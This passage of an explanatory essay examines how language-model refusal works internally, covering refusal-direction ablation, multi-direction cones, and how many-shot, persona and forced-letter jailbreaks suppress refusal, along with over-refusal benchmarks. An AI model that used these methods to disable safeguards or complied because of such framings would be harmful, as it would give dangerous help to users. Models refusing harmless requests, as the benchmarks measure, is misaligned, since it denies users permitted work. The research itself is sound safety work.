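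The remainder has no component along r̂, since 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. Its length is 4, down from 5, so most of the activation remains even in this two-dimensional example. An activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so removing one can leave nearly everything else the model represents intact. Adding a vector of length 2 along r̂, which is (1.2, 1.6), instead turns (5, 0) into (6.2, 1.6) and raises the component from 3 to 5.

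The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction throughout the network, the models refused much less often, and a separate classifier labeled many of their answers unsafe. The researchers needed the classifier because they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can't distinguish a real answer from nonsense.

They then added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally listed them. With the direction added, it refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous and strain the body.

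The model gave a reason for refusing, but the researchers' intervention caused the refusal, not any fact about yoga. The added direction may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal, after which the model wrote the kind of reason that usually follows one. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Zhao and colleagues later separated harm from refusal, and their results favour the second explanation.

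Removing the direction did little damage to most other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. But scores fell consistently across the models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Llama 3 70B lost 2.3 percentage points. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a model might ordinarily refuse to accept the premise, so the lower scores may come from the model's reduced tendency to refuse.

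A forum post from the same year, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, describes the idea behind the experiment, which is that all refusals pass through a single bottleneck feature. If so, erasing that feature should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal. Both predictions held, but many different signals could still converge at such a bottleneck.

### More than one direction

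Suppose a model refuses when the combined strength of two signals exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces each signal at strength 3. Removing either signal leaves a total of 3, so the model answers. Adding either signal at strength 6 to a harmless request makes the model refuse. A researcher who had found only one of the signals would get the same results as Arditi and colleagues, and might conclude that it was the only one.

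Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it end refusals of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones alone. Many directions met both conditions, and they formed cones. A cone contains every direction that one can make by combining a few basic directions b₁ to bₙ in non-negative amounts:

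r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

In two dimensions, with basic directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions increased. Their effectiveness fell faster in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones.

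The basic directions of a cone may not control separate mechanisms, even though they are at right angles to each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction at right angles to the original refusal direction, the original also became weaker in later layers. Later layers compute new activations from earlier ones, so a change along one direction can spread to another.

They therefore used a stricter standard, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one left the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. Several directions in each model approximately met this standard and still affected refusal, though each new one tended to have less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together reduced refusal more than removing one, but removing several versions of the original direction, taken from different layers, did not.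 This is fairly good evidence that more than one process contributes to refusal. It would be stronger if the researchers had not trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have limited how different the directions could be.

The same work strengthens one part of the 2024 result by showing that some of the apparent damage to other abilities came from removing an imprecise direction. Removing the original direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8, but removing a direction trained to have fewer side effects lowered it only to 56.7.

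### Eleven ways to decline

Language models decline requests for many reasons besides danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an earlier Qwen 7B. Some concerned hate speech or help with crime. Others were unrelated to safety, such as replies to questions that were too incomplete to answer, required abilities the model lacked, or treated it as a human being. One kind covered harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

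Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of refusal by the same method of subtracting averages. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for refusals over missing information or ability. But adding almost any of the directions had much the same effect. On a test set that was half harmful and half harmless, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever of the 11 directions the researchers added. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen, which barely changed refusal rates.

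The directions did change how the models refused. A direction derived from questions that treat the model as human made the model stress that it was not a person. One derived from incomplete questions made it say briefly that it didn't understand. Safety directions made it mention harm and illegality. As in the yoga example, the explanation depended on the intervention rather than the request. A refusal that names a specific danger is therefore weak evidence that the model refused because of that danger.

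Removing directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused requests that each model stopped refusing after the removal of a direction computed from either general safety refusals or a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal.

| Model | Safety direction removed | Mixed direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 12.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.8% | 81.1% |

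A simple model can explain most of this. Suppose each direction is the sum of a component common to all refusals and a component specific to its kind, and that all these components have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Any two of the 11 directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the measured range. Adding any one direction adds the common component, so each can cause refusal. But removing one leaves about 71% of the common component's length, because the direction is only half common. In an average of all 11, the specific components mostly cancel out, so removing that average leaves only about 29%.

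The figures for single directions are still surprisingly low given how well a single direction worked in 2024. They are also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where removing the safety direction nearly ended refusals on the safety tests but left 30% to 50% of the other kinds of refusal in place. The two measurements may have used different mixtures of requests. Either way, safety refusals and refusals for missing information seem to have a good deal in common, so at least some of what they share is about declining rather than danger.

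Sparse autoencoders show the components in finer detail. In Gemma and Llama, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to a topic or a style of reply. This fits Yeo and colleagues' earlier finding that several kinds of harm feature feed into shared refusal features.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that some of the features involved in refusal are backups. They identified sets of features whose removal ended refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Before removal, 1,656 of the 2,538 features in the Gemma set and 77 of the 110 in the Llama set had been inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. When they removed only the features that had been active, many refusals came back. The most likely explanation is that the backups become active when earlier features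 are removed.

Backups make any removal experiment harder to interpret. If refusal stops, the removed component was involved, but if refusal continues, the component may still have been involved until a backup replaced it. Prakash and colleagues also found that automatically generated labels tied most of the features to punctuation or computer code, and only a minority to harm and violence. That could mean refusal depends on superficial properties of the text, but it could equally mean the labels are poor.

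### Models that reason before they answer

Removing the refusal direction worked less reliably in the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied. They computed one version of the direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain-of-thought tokens. Removal still increased harmful answers in all four.

Removing the direction also weakened other abilities more. Scores on benign reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms, so a model that had scored 80% would drop to between 76% and 56%. In the 2024 experiment, Llama 3 70B's arithmetic score had fallen by less than half a percentage point. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal in reasoning models is less cleanly separable from other abilities, at least along one direction.

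They did not establish why. Written reasoning may give the model a second way to reach a refusal. If a model has written that a request violates its policy, that sentence becomes part of its input and can influence later tokens even after researchers have removed the direction from the activations. The greater damage might have a different cause. In a model trained to reason about policy, a direction that separates refusals from compliance could also capture something about careful reasoning in general, so removing it would harm both refusal and reasoning.

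An example from GPT-OSS-20B suggests that removing the direction affects the model's reasoning as well as its final refusal. Given a request about an illegal drug laboratory, the unmodified model reasoned that its policy disallowed helping, and it refused. With the direction removed, the model speculated in its chain of thought that the user might be a scientist with a legitimate research facility, noted that part of the wording hinted at secrecy, and then helped. If the removal had disabled only the act of refusing, the reasoning would probably still have classed the request as disallowed. The direction may have carried part of the assessment, or a model that is on course to comply may write the sort of reasoning that usually comes before compliance. A single illustrative example can't show which explanation is right.

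In some reasoning models, the chain of thought makes refusal less likely. Yin and colleagues, who described the sudden fall in refusal scores at the end of reasoning, also cut the reasoning short and made the models answer at once. The fall became smaller and the models refused more often. So a model that reasons for longer doesn't always take more relevant considerations into account when deciding whether to refuse, even though it has more opportunity to.

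### Separable but not necessarily encapsulated

Cutting the nerves to a chess player's hand would stop her from moving the pieces, but she could still talk, do sums and analyse the position. Stimulating the same nerves would make her hand move for no reason connected with the game. Cutting the nerves to her eyelid would stop her blinking just as selectively. Blinking is a reflex, while a chess move was Fodor's example of a response that depends on what a person wants and believes. Cutting a nerve therefore shows which path the output takes, but not what determined it.

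The same is true of removing the refusal direction. The table gives invented values for the question about cleaning products, again for a model that responds to the phrase "poisonous gas" and one that weighs the circumstances. In this example, both models refuse when the component along the refusal direction is above 4.

| | Bare question | Question with the hotel supervisor's explanation | Either question, direction removed | Everyday question, 6 added |
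|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the phrase | 6, refuses | 6, refuses | 0, answers | 6, refuses |
| Weighs the circumstances | 6, refuses | 1, answers | 0, answers | 6, refuses |

The last two columns correspond to the interventions of 2024, and the models behave identically in both. Only the second column distinguishes them.

Selective removal is good evidence that refusal is separable from other abilities, particularly in models that answer without reasoning first, which corresponds to Fodor's mark of characteristic breakdown. If a single direction carries most of the signal, refusal also has something like a shallow output, because the component along that direction at any one token is a single number. That number can convey how strongly to refuse but not why. Removal doesn't show whether refusal is encapsulated, because encapsulation concerns the information used to produce the number,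 and a fully informed decision can be reduced to one number as easily as a crude one.

A refusal mechanism can be easy to disable and still be sophisticated, because the ease of disabling it depends on the channel that carries the output, not on the process that produces it. A building's fire alarm may combine readings from hundreds of sensors and still fall silent when someone cuts the wire to the bell.

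### What reaches the refusal direction

A few experiments have begun to trace what influences the direction. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) measured which features in early layers most influence it for a given prompt. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential was a feature for sexual content. The direction therefore responds to what a request is about, but a link between hugging and sexual content looks more like a crude association of topics than an assessment of what an answer would do. In *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, on LessWrong, Arditi called the published examples "very cherry-picked" and thought the method worked mainly for prompts close to the border between refusal and help.

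Text unrelated to harm can also affect the direction. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues studied a meaningless string of characters that stopped the model from refusing. The string reduced the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it strong. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the user's instruction, but with the string present they drew mainly on the string. The harmful request was still in the prompt, but much less of it reached the process that produces refusal. This was one string in one small model, but it clearly shows that refusal can change even when the added text gives no reason to comply.

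*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that a model's persona can influence its response after the refusal signal has formed. Zhong and Li computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under contrasting instructions about the model's character. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, though more than half of the resulting outputs were incoherent or otherwise unusable. The persona direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so it was not simply its reverse.

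Removing the persona direction in the same layer where Zhong and Li had added it brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this mostly undid their own intervention. Removing it two layers later is more informative, because that restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction in an early layer did not bring refusals back, but adding it in late layers raised them to as much as 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computed a refusal signal and that the persona prevented its expression. The persona's effect was weaker in Qwen2.5 7B, where refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

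So something besides the content of the request can influence refusal. But a compliant character is not evidence that an answer would do less harm, so the change does not meet Pylyshyn's condition.

The 2024 experiment suggests that a model may be able to use safety instructions to avoid harmful answers even without the direction that normally carries refusal. Llama 2's developer supplied standing instructions with explicit safety guidelines. After Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of test requests with those instructions and 62.9% without them. The Qwen models' standing instructions are minimal, and including them made little difference. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the instructions did not fully explain this contrast, and that the two model families respond differently to such instructions in general.

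### A direct test of encapsulation

A direct test would keep the request the same, change a relevant fact, and measure both the model's answer and its activation along the refusal direction. If the model weighs the circumstances, that activation should fall when a user asking about cleaning products manages hotel cleaners and rise when the user has threatened a neighbour.

The facts should sometimes be implicit. A user might mention a staff rota and a supply cupboard several messages earlier without stating her job. A trigger that has learned to weaken at the words "I train cleaning staff" would miss these clues, but a process with access to the model's understanding of the conversation could use them.

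Researchers would also have to confirm that the model can identify why the user wants the answer, for instance by asking it in a copy of the same conversation. If it can't, an unchanged refusal shows only that the model failed to identify the user's purpose.

In a stronger version, researchers would copy the activations that encode the user's purpose from one conversation into another, much as Reblitz-Richardson copied moral directions between harmful and harmless requests. They would then check both the refusal component and the answer. As a control, they would copy an irrelevant difference of the same size. They would need to track several refusal directions, because information about the purpose might act through one that the original method misses. They would also need to include requests at various distances from the border between refusing and helping, because a strong refusal might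 weaken considerably without turning into help.

The clearest sign of encapsulation would be if, across many requests, copying the fact changed the model's estimate of harm but not its refusals.

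## What many-shot and persona jailbreaks show

Jailbreaks nearly reverse that experiment. The request stays just as harmful, but another part of the prompt changes and the model stops refusing. A many-shot jailbreak fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. A persona jailbreak asks the model to play a character who would comply.

### Two readings and a criterion

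Many-shot and persona jailbreaks may work only by keeping the trigger for refusal from firing, which would be compatible with the reflex view. They could also count against that view, since text outside the request changes whether the model refuses, and this suggests that other information can influence refusal. But a reflex can fail without any change in judgment. If the lights go out just as a friend jabs a finger at your eye, you won't blink, even though you haven't reconsidered whether he would hurt you.

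The reflex and judgment readings both predict that the model will comply, so we can't choose between them by counting successful jailbreaks. A change in refusals is evidence of judgment if the added context bears on whether helping would do harm and the change is in the direction the context supports. If refusals change in response to context that has no bearing on harm, the context has bypassed the refusal without giving the model a reason to drop it. This test applies Pylyshyn's condition to the question of whether helping would do harm, which is what a safety refusal is supposed to depend on.

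A genuine professional reason for a request is relevant to whether the answer will cause harm. If a user who asks about cleaning products trains hotel staff, the answer is more likely to prevent an accident than to cause one. Even a false claim to that job is relevant to harm. *Who's asking?* (2024) reports that models' willingness to answer harmful requests depends on the user's character. It compared users who were altruistic and law-abiding, users who were selfish and unlawful, and, as a baseline, someone who prefers coffee to tea. A law-abiding user is less likely to misuse an answer, so a judgment could reasonably take that into account. But a trait like altruism is weak evidence about a particular request, and a model that had only learned to refuse less often when it sees approving words would behave in much the same way.

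Dozens of examples of an assistant answering dangerous questions are not a good reason to answer another, because they don't make the next answer any less dangerous. An assigned character is usually not a good reason either, because it changes who is speaking but not who will read the answer. Role-play can sometimes indicate a harmless purpose, such as writing a novel, but working instructions would still work in real life.

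### How examples add up

Anil and colleagues, who described many-shot jailbreaking in 2024, found that it becomes more effective as the number of examples grows, roughly according to a power law. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same relationship in Llama 3.1 8B. The law concerns the model's surprise at a harmful answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. With n examples in the prompt, the surprise is

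L(n) = C n^(−α)

where C and α are constants that depend on the model and the kind of request. Suppose, with invented values, that C is 4 and α is 0.5. The surprise is then 4 after one example, 1 after 16 and 0.5 after 64, and the probability of the harmful answer rises from about 2% to 37% and then 61%. There is no number of examples at which the effect suddenly begins.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain such curves as the result of accumulating evidence. In their account, the model starts with a low probability that it should behave like a certain character, and each example in the prompt raises it. By Bayes' rule,

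log posterior odds = log prior odds + log (P(examples | character) / P(examples | not that character)).

If the examples were independent, each would add the same amount to the total evidence. The data fit better if later examples count for less, with the total after n examples growing as n^(1−α). For instance, if the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the evidence, in natural log-odds, is n^0.6, the probability of the character is about 5% after 10 examples, 50% after 25 and 97% after 50. Behaviour changes slowly at first and then quickly, even though every example has the same kind of effect.

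Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would endorse a statement. The examples in the prompt displayed traits such as psychopathy, narcissism or moral nihilism. Their equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers on held-out data. They also shifted the whole curve by adding a direction for the trait to the model's activations, as if the model had started from different prior odds.

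These predictions are impressive, but they don't establish that the model is weighing evidence in any richer sense. A single artificial neuron also produces an S-shaped response to the sum of its inputs, so a trigger that examples gradually suppress could follow the same curve. The model also only had to agree or disagree with statements, which is different from being asked to do something dangerous.

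*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) offers another explanation, in which processing many examples changes the model's behaviour much as a little fine-tuning would, but temporarily and without changing the weights. On this account, the model doesn't reconsider its refusals, just as it doesn't when a developer trains them away. The two explanations may still be compatible, because some researchers think fine-tuning itself works roughly like updating on evidence.

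Earlier work had suggested that ordinary fine-tuning increases the number of examples a jailbreak needs, but that each added example still makes the jailbreak more effective. In Bayesian terms, this is roughly equivalent to lowering the prior odds. Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result when they trained Llama on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained many bad examples followed by an appropriate reply. Adding examples then had much less effect, and often none, and the model almost never gave a harmful answer even at the greatest length tested. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn ordinary patterns from examples. Developers can therefore train a model to give less weight to examples of misbehaviour without making it ignore all examples.

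### Holding the model in its default character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while each model played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while it answered as its default character. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default character minus the average for the roles. When given harmful questions along with a character likely to answer them, the models produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the character.

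The researchers then prevented the activations from moving too far from the default character. If v is the axis scaled to a length of 1 and τ is the lowest value allowed along it, an activation h becomes

h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0).

If τ is 5, the formula raises an activation that measures 2 along the axis to 5 and leaves one that measures 7 unchanged. Applying this in several layers at once reduced harmful responses in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

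The prompt still contained the description of the character and the harmful question. The intervention changed only how far the model could depart from its usual character, so that departure must account for much of the jailbreak's effect. If the description had worked by giving the model a good reason to help, it is not obvious why the intervention would have undone its effect.

When activations were pushed towards the default character, the models in most cases still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer rather than a stock apology. For example, when asked about disrupting businesses that damage the environment, Llama proposed a boycott and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. The default character seems to involve a broader tendency to avoid harm, of which refusal is only one part.

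### What happens to the assessment of harm

Zhao and colleagues found that some kinds of jailbreak made the model comply with requests that it still represented as harmful. They had identified separate internal signals for harm and refusal in plain requests, then examined both in jailbroken ones. The refusal signal was low across the jailbreaks they tested, but for some kinds the harm signal remained strong. If those jailbreaks had worked by making the requests look safe to the model, the harm signal should have fallen.

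They also built a classifier that labels a request as harmful or harmless according to which kind of request its activation is closer to. Using Qwen2's activations, it labeled as harmful 75% of the persuasion jailbreaks that Qwen2 had complied with. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, identified 17.8%. So for about three quarters of these prompts, Qwen2 had not come to represent the request as safe. It may have done so for the rest. That would be less surprising with persuasion than with a string of examples, because persuasion can include claims relevant to whether the request is harmful.

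Chua and colleagues found that jailbreaks differ in how they affect the two signals. The table shows the signals during successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B, measured in a late layer before the model began to answer. Results for Qwen-2.5-7B were similar.

| What the jailbreak changes | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain harmful request) | Present | Present |
| The model's character | Present | Suppressed |
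| The wording of the request | Suppressed | Present |
| The form of the request, by disguising it as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Persona jailbreaks fit the second reading well, because the model still assesses the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. Rewording changes the assessment itself, so the model misjudges the request, and its compliance is little evidence about whether refusal can use a correct assessment. The rewording result is also hard to reconcile with any simple account of the refusal direction, since the model complied while that direction was active. These are measurements of activations, so they don't show which signal caused the outcome.

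With the persona and rewording jailbreaks, both signals became strong again within the first 32 tokens of the harmful answer. The model could detect that its answer was harmful but usually continued, much as models do when someone else has written the start of a harmful answer.

A character can even overcome an opening refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a method that strengthens the refusal signal when it detects a harmful prompt. The method more than halved the success of persona jailbreaks, but in many of the remaining cases the model began to refuse and then drifted back into character. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, beginning the answer with a few words of apology was enough to keep even a model without safety training mostly safe. Those prompts contained no character, whereas a character in the prompt continues to influence every token of the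 answer.

### Asking for a single letter

Context can also suppress refusal without a character or any examples. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a standard set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and on the same questions rewritten without the options. Both models refused some of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. Llama chose the correct option about as often on questions it usually refused in open form as on questions it never refused.

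The researchers tested the instruction to reply with only a letter separately from the sentence that introduced the question as multiple choice. They estimated refusal from the probability that Llama's answer would start with "I", as nearly all its refusals did. On questions Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, this probability was about 0.5 without the letter instruction and 0.05 with it. With only the introductory sentence, it was between 0.34 and 0.52. Qwen behaved similarly.

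An instruction about the form of the answer nearly eliminated refusal, while the introductory sentence had little effect. A model that was weighing harm should have responded more to the introductory sentence, because it at least hints that the user is taking a test. The format arguably does bear on harm, since a letter contains less information than a full explanation, and OpenAI's current policy takes into account how much an answer would help someone do harm. But the options are already in the prompt, so the user still learns from the letter which one is correct.

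Llama's activations suggest that the refusal never formed. For questions it usually refused, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 in open form. In multiple-choice form it was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The model chose a letter in its middle layers. When the researchers disabled ten attention heads that promoted the answer letters, the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads changed little. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, although most of the suppression remained. Disabling the corresponding heads in Qwen did not restore refusal.

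This is what one would expect if refusal depends heavily on the first token of the answer. The format instruction fills that token with something else, so the model can't begin with the apology that normally starts a refusal.

### Ignoring context or judging its relevance

Some developers already train models on something like the criterion proposed here. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat the text around a harmful request in a jailbreak as an irrelevant cue and train the model to respond as it would to the request alone. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) similarly calls jailbreaking a failure of invariance, because the surface of the prompt changes but the harmful intent does not.

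On one test, Irpan and colleagues reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also became considerably less willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. A gentler method, which trained the model's activations rather than its answers to match, largely avoided this side effect but stopped far fewer jailbreaks. The researchers warn that a model trained in these ways might learn to ignore too much.

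A model should disregard context that has no bearing on harm. But if it learns to disregard context in general, its refusals become more encapsulated as well as harder to get around. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested for this with hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. They applied four kinds of consistency training to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, then checked whether the models still followed correct hints. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Adjusting the training to account for whether a hint was correct mostly weakened the training's effect overall.

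These hints gave no reasons, so a model had no good way to tell a correct hint from a wrong one unless it already knew the answer. A hotel supervisor's explanation gives a model more to evaluate. Even so, the experiment shows why resistance to jailbreaks is poor evidence of judgment. A model that refuses everyone who asks about poisonous gas would resist an assigned character, but it would also refuse the supervisor.

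### A judgment about the wrong question

A defender of the judgment view can reply that the criterion assumes the model is trying to assess harm. Perhaps it is working out its role and what someone in that role would do next. A new clerk who sees his colleagues wave every visitor through may reasonably conclude that this is how the office works, but he hasn't considered whether the next visitor is dangerous.

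*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns in pre-training to predict what many different characters would write, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. The conversation then gives the model further evidence about how the Assistant behaves. This would explain why a model tends to continue a harmful answer that someone else has begun, since an Assistant that has started to comply will probably keep complying. The same reasoning applies to a long series of compliant examples, which is strong evidence that the Assistant complies even though it gives no evidence about whether a request is harmful.

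Two findings support this reply. Lu and colleagues had models play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked them something harmful. The roles "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the default character, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. If any unusual framing were enough to prevent a reflexive refusal, the two roles should have produced similar results. Ackerman and Panickssery found that many-shot jailbreaks became weaker when the examples lacked the usual markers of the assistant's own turns, and stopped working in three of four test sets. Examples with those markers are better evidence of how this assistant behaves, although the model may also have learned to respond to the markers themselves.

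Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests often become malicious in other ways, but this largely stops if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues point out that the code is the same in both cases but implies different things about the writer's character. Researchers could run a similar test on many-shot jailbreaks by telling the model, truthfully, that the examples came from a different system with a known fault. Refusals should return if the model is inferring its role from the examples, but the statement should make much less difference if the examples act like temporary training.

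If this reply is right, refusal is penetrable by information about the model's role. That would satisfy Pylyshyn's general condition, because the change makes sense given what the context implies about the character, but it would not make refusal a judgment about harm. In the persona jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues studied, the model still represented the request as harmful but followed the role anyway.

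The account doesn't cover every case. Some meaningless strings of text stop models from refusing, and it is hard to see how these strings, or the demand for a single letter, could be evidence about anyone's character. Marks and colleagues suggest that the strings exploit faults in the model that corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant. Some refusals also persist without the Assistant role. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document about producing a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in it, the model changed the subject every time.

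## Whether models refuse against their own assessment

Under a persona jailbreak, a model can help with a request that it still represents as harmful. In the opposite case, a model would refuse a request that it had correctly assessed as acceptable. This is the closest counterpart to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and found them equal. It also resembles recalcitrant fear, in which a person stays afraid of something they believe is safe.

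Models refuse some harmless requests even though their activations resemble those for other harmless requests, which is some evidence that they refuse against their own assessment. But researchers can only infer an assessment from activations. A more convincing case would be a model that stated that a request was harmless and then refused it, preferably in the same reply, since the viewer of the illusion sees the false appearance while knowing it is false.

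### Safe requests that sound dangerous

A model over-refuses when it declines a request that deserved help. An early test, XSTest, consists of 250 harmless questions that people wrote to resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. By 2024 the test had become too easy, and Llama 3 70B answered nearly all the questions properly. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful requests and then rewrite each one into five harmless requests that still sounded risky. Three other models voted on which of these were safe, leaving 80,000. A harder set of about 1,000 contains safe requests that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

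Among 32 tested models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

Models that differed only in caution would produce this pattern. Suppose every model scores requests for danger. In this invented example, harmful requests average 3, harmless ones that sound risky average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A model that refuses everything above 2.5 refuses 69% of the harmful requests and 31% of the harmless ones. A more cautious model with a threshold of 1 refuses 98% and 84%. To refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, a model has to separate the two groups further. If the harmless requests averaged 0, a threshold of 1 would still stop 98% of the harmful requests but only 16% of the harmless ones. The scores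 could come from a list of alarming words or from careful thought about consequences, so the correlation between the two refusal rates doesn't show whether refusals are reflexes or judgments.

Later results disagree about how strong the trade-off is. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a similar rank correlation of 0.836. But Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The studies were partly measuring different things. Cui and colleagues counted whether a model rejected a harmful request, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted whether its answer contained anything unsafe, so answering a harmful request harmlessly is a success only on the second measure. On that measure, a model can be good or bad at both accepting harmless requests and avoiding unsafe answers. Qwen-2.5-7B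 refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model of the same size, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

Over-refusal persists in recent commercial models, although XSTest hardly detects it any more. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six of these models in August 2026. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused. The first three sets contain harmless requests, and the last contains harmful ones.

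| Test set | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 80.8 | 97.8 | 82.1 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 94.9 |

The six models rank in nearly the same order on the hard set and on StrongREJECT, with a correlation of about 0.93. The trade-off therefore still seems to hold, though the sample is small.

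These figures exclude requests that a separate classifier stopped before the model finished answering. For Opus 5, the classifier stopped another 17.4% of the hard set, and it accounted for about half of the refusals across all 7,664 requests in Jordan's collection. Classifier refusals are not evidence about how the model decides, though users may not be able to tell them from the model's own.

### A word out of place

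An over-refusing model may have misjudged the request, in which case its refusal agrees with its assessment. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) comes closer to showing a model refusing against its own assessment. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita inserted an unrelated alarming word into harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B often answered. In a fresh conversation, they asked the model to name the word that someone had inserted by accident, and they kept the cases in which it could do so more than 90% of the time. The word still raised refusals by 19 to 33 percentage points, depending on its position.

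The model could recognise that the alarming word didn't belong in the request when asked in a separate conversation, but it didn't do so while answering. When the researchers added alarming words to harmless requests that the model almost never refused, its refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words, and 98.6% of those refusals treated the word as part of what the user wanted.

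Replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test, because the request keeps its meaning. Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests that the models had refused and swapped one influential word for a less alarming synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight open models, while swapping an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. By Pylyshyn's condition, the refusals that disappeared were responses to wording. However, other models, not people, checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and the largest of the eight models had only 27 billion parameters.

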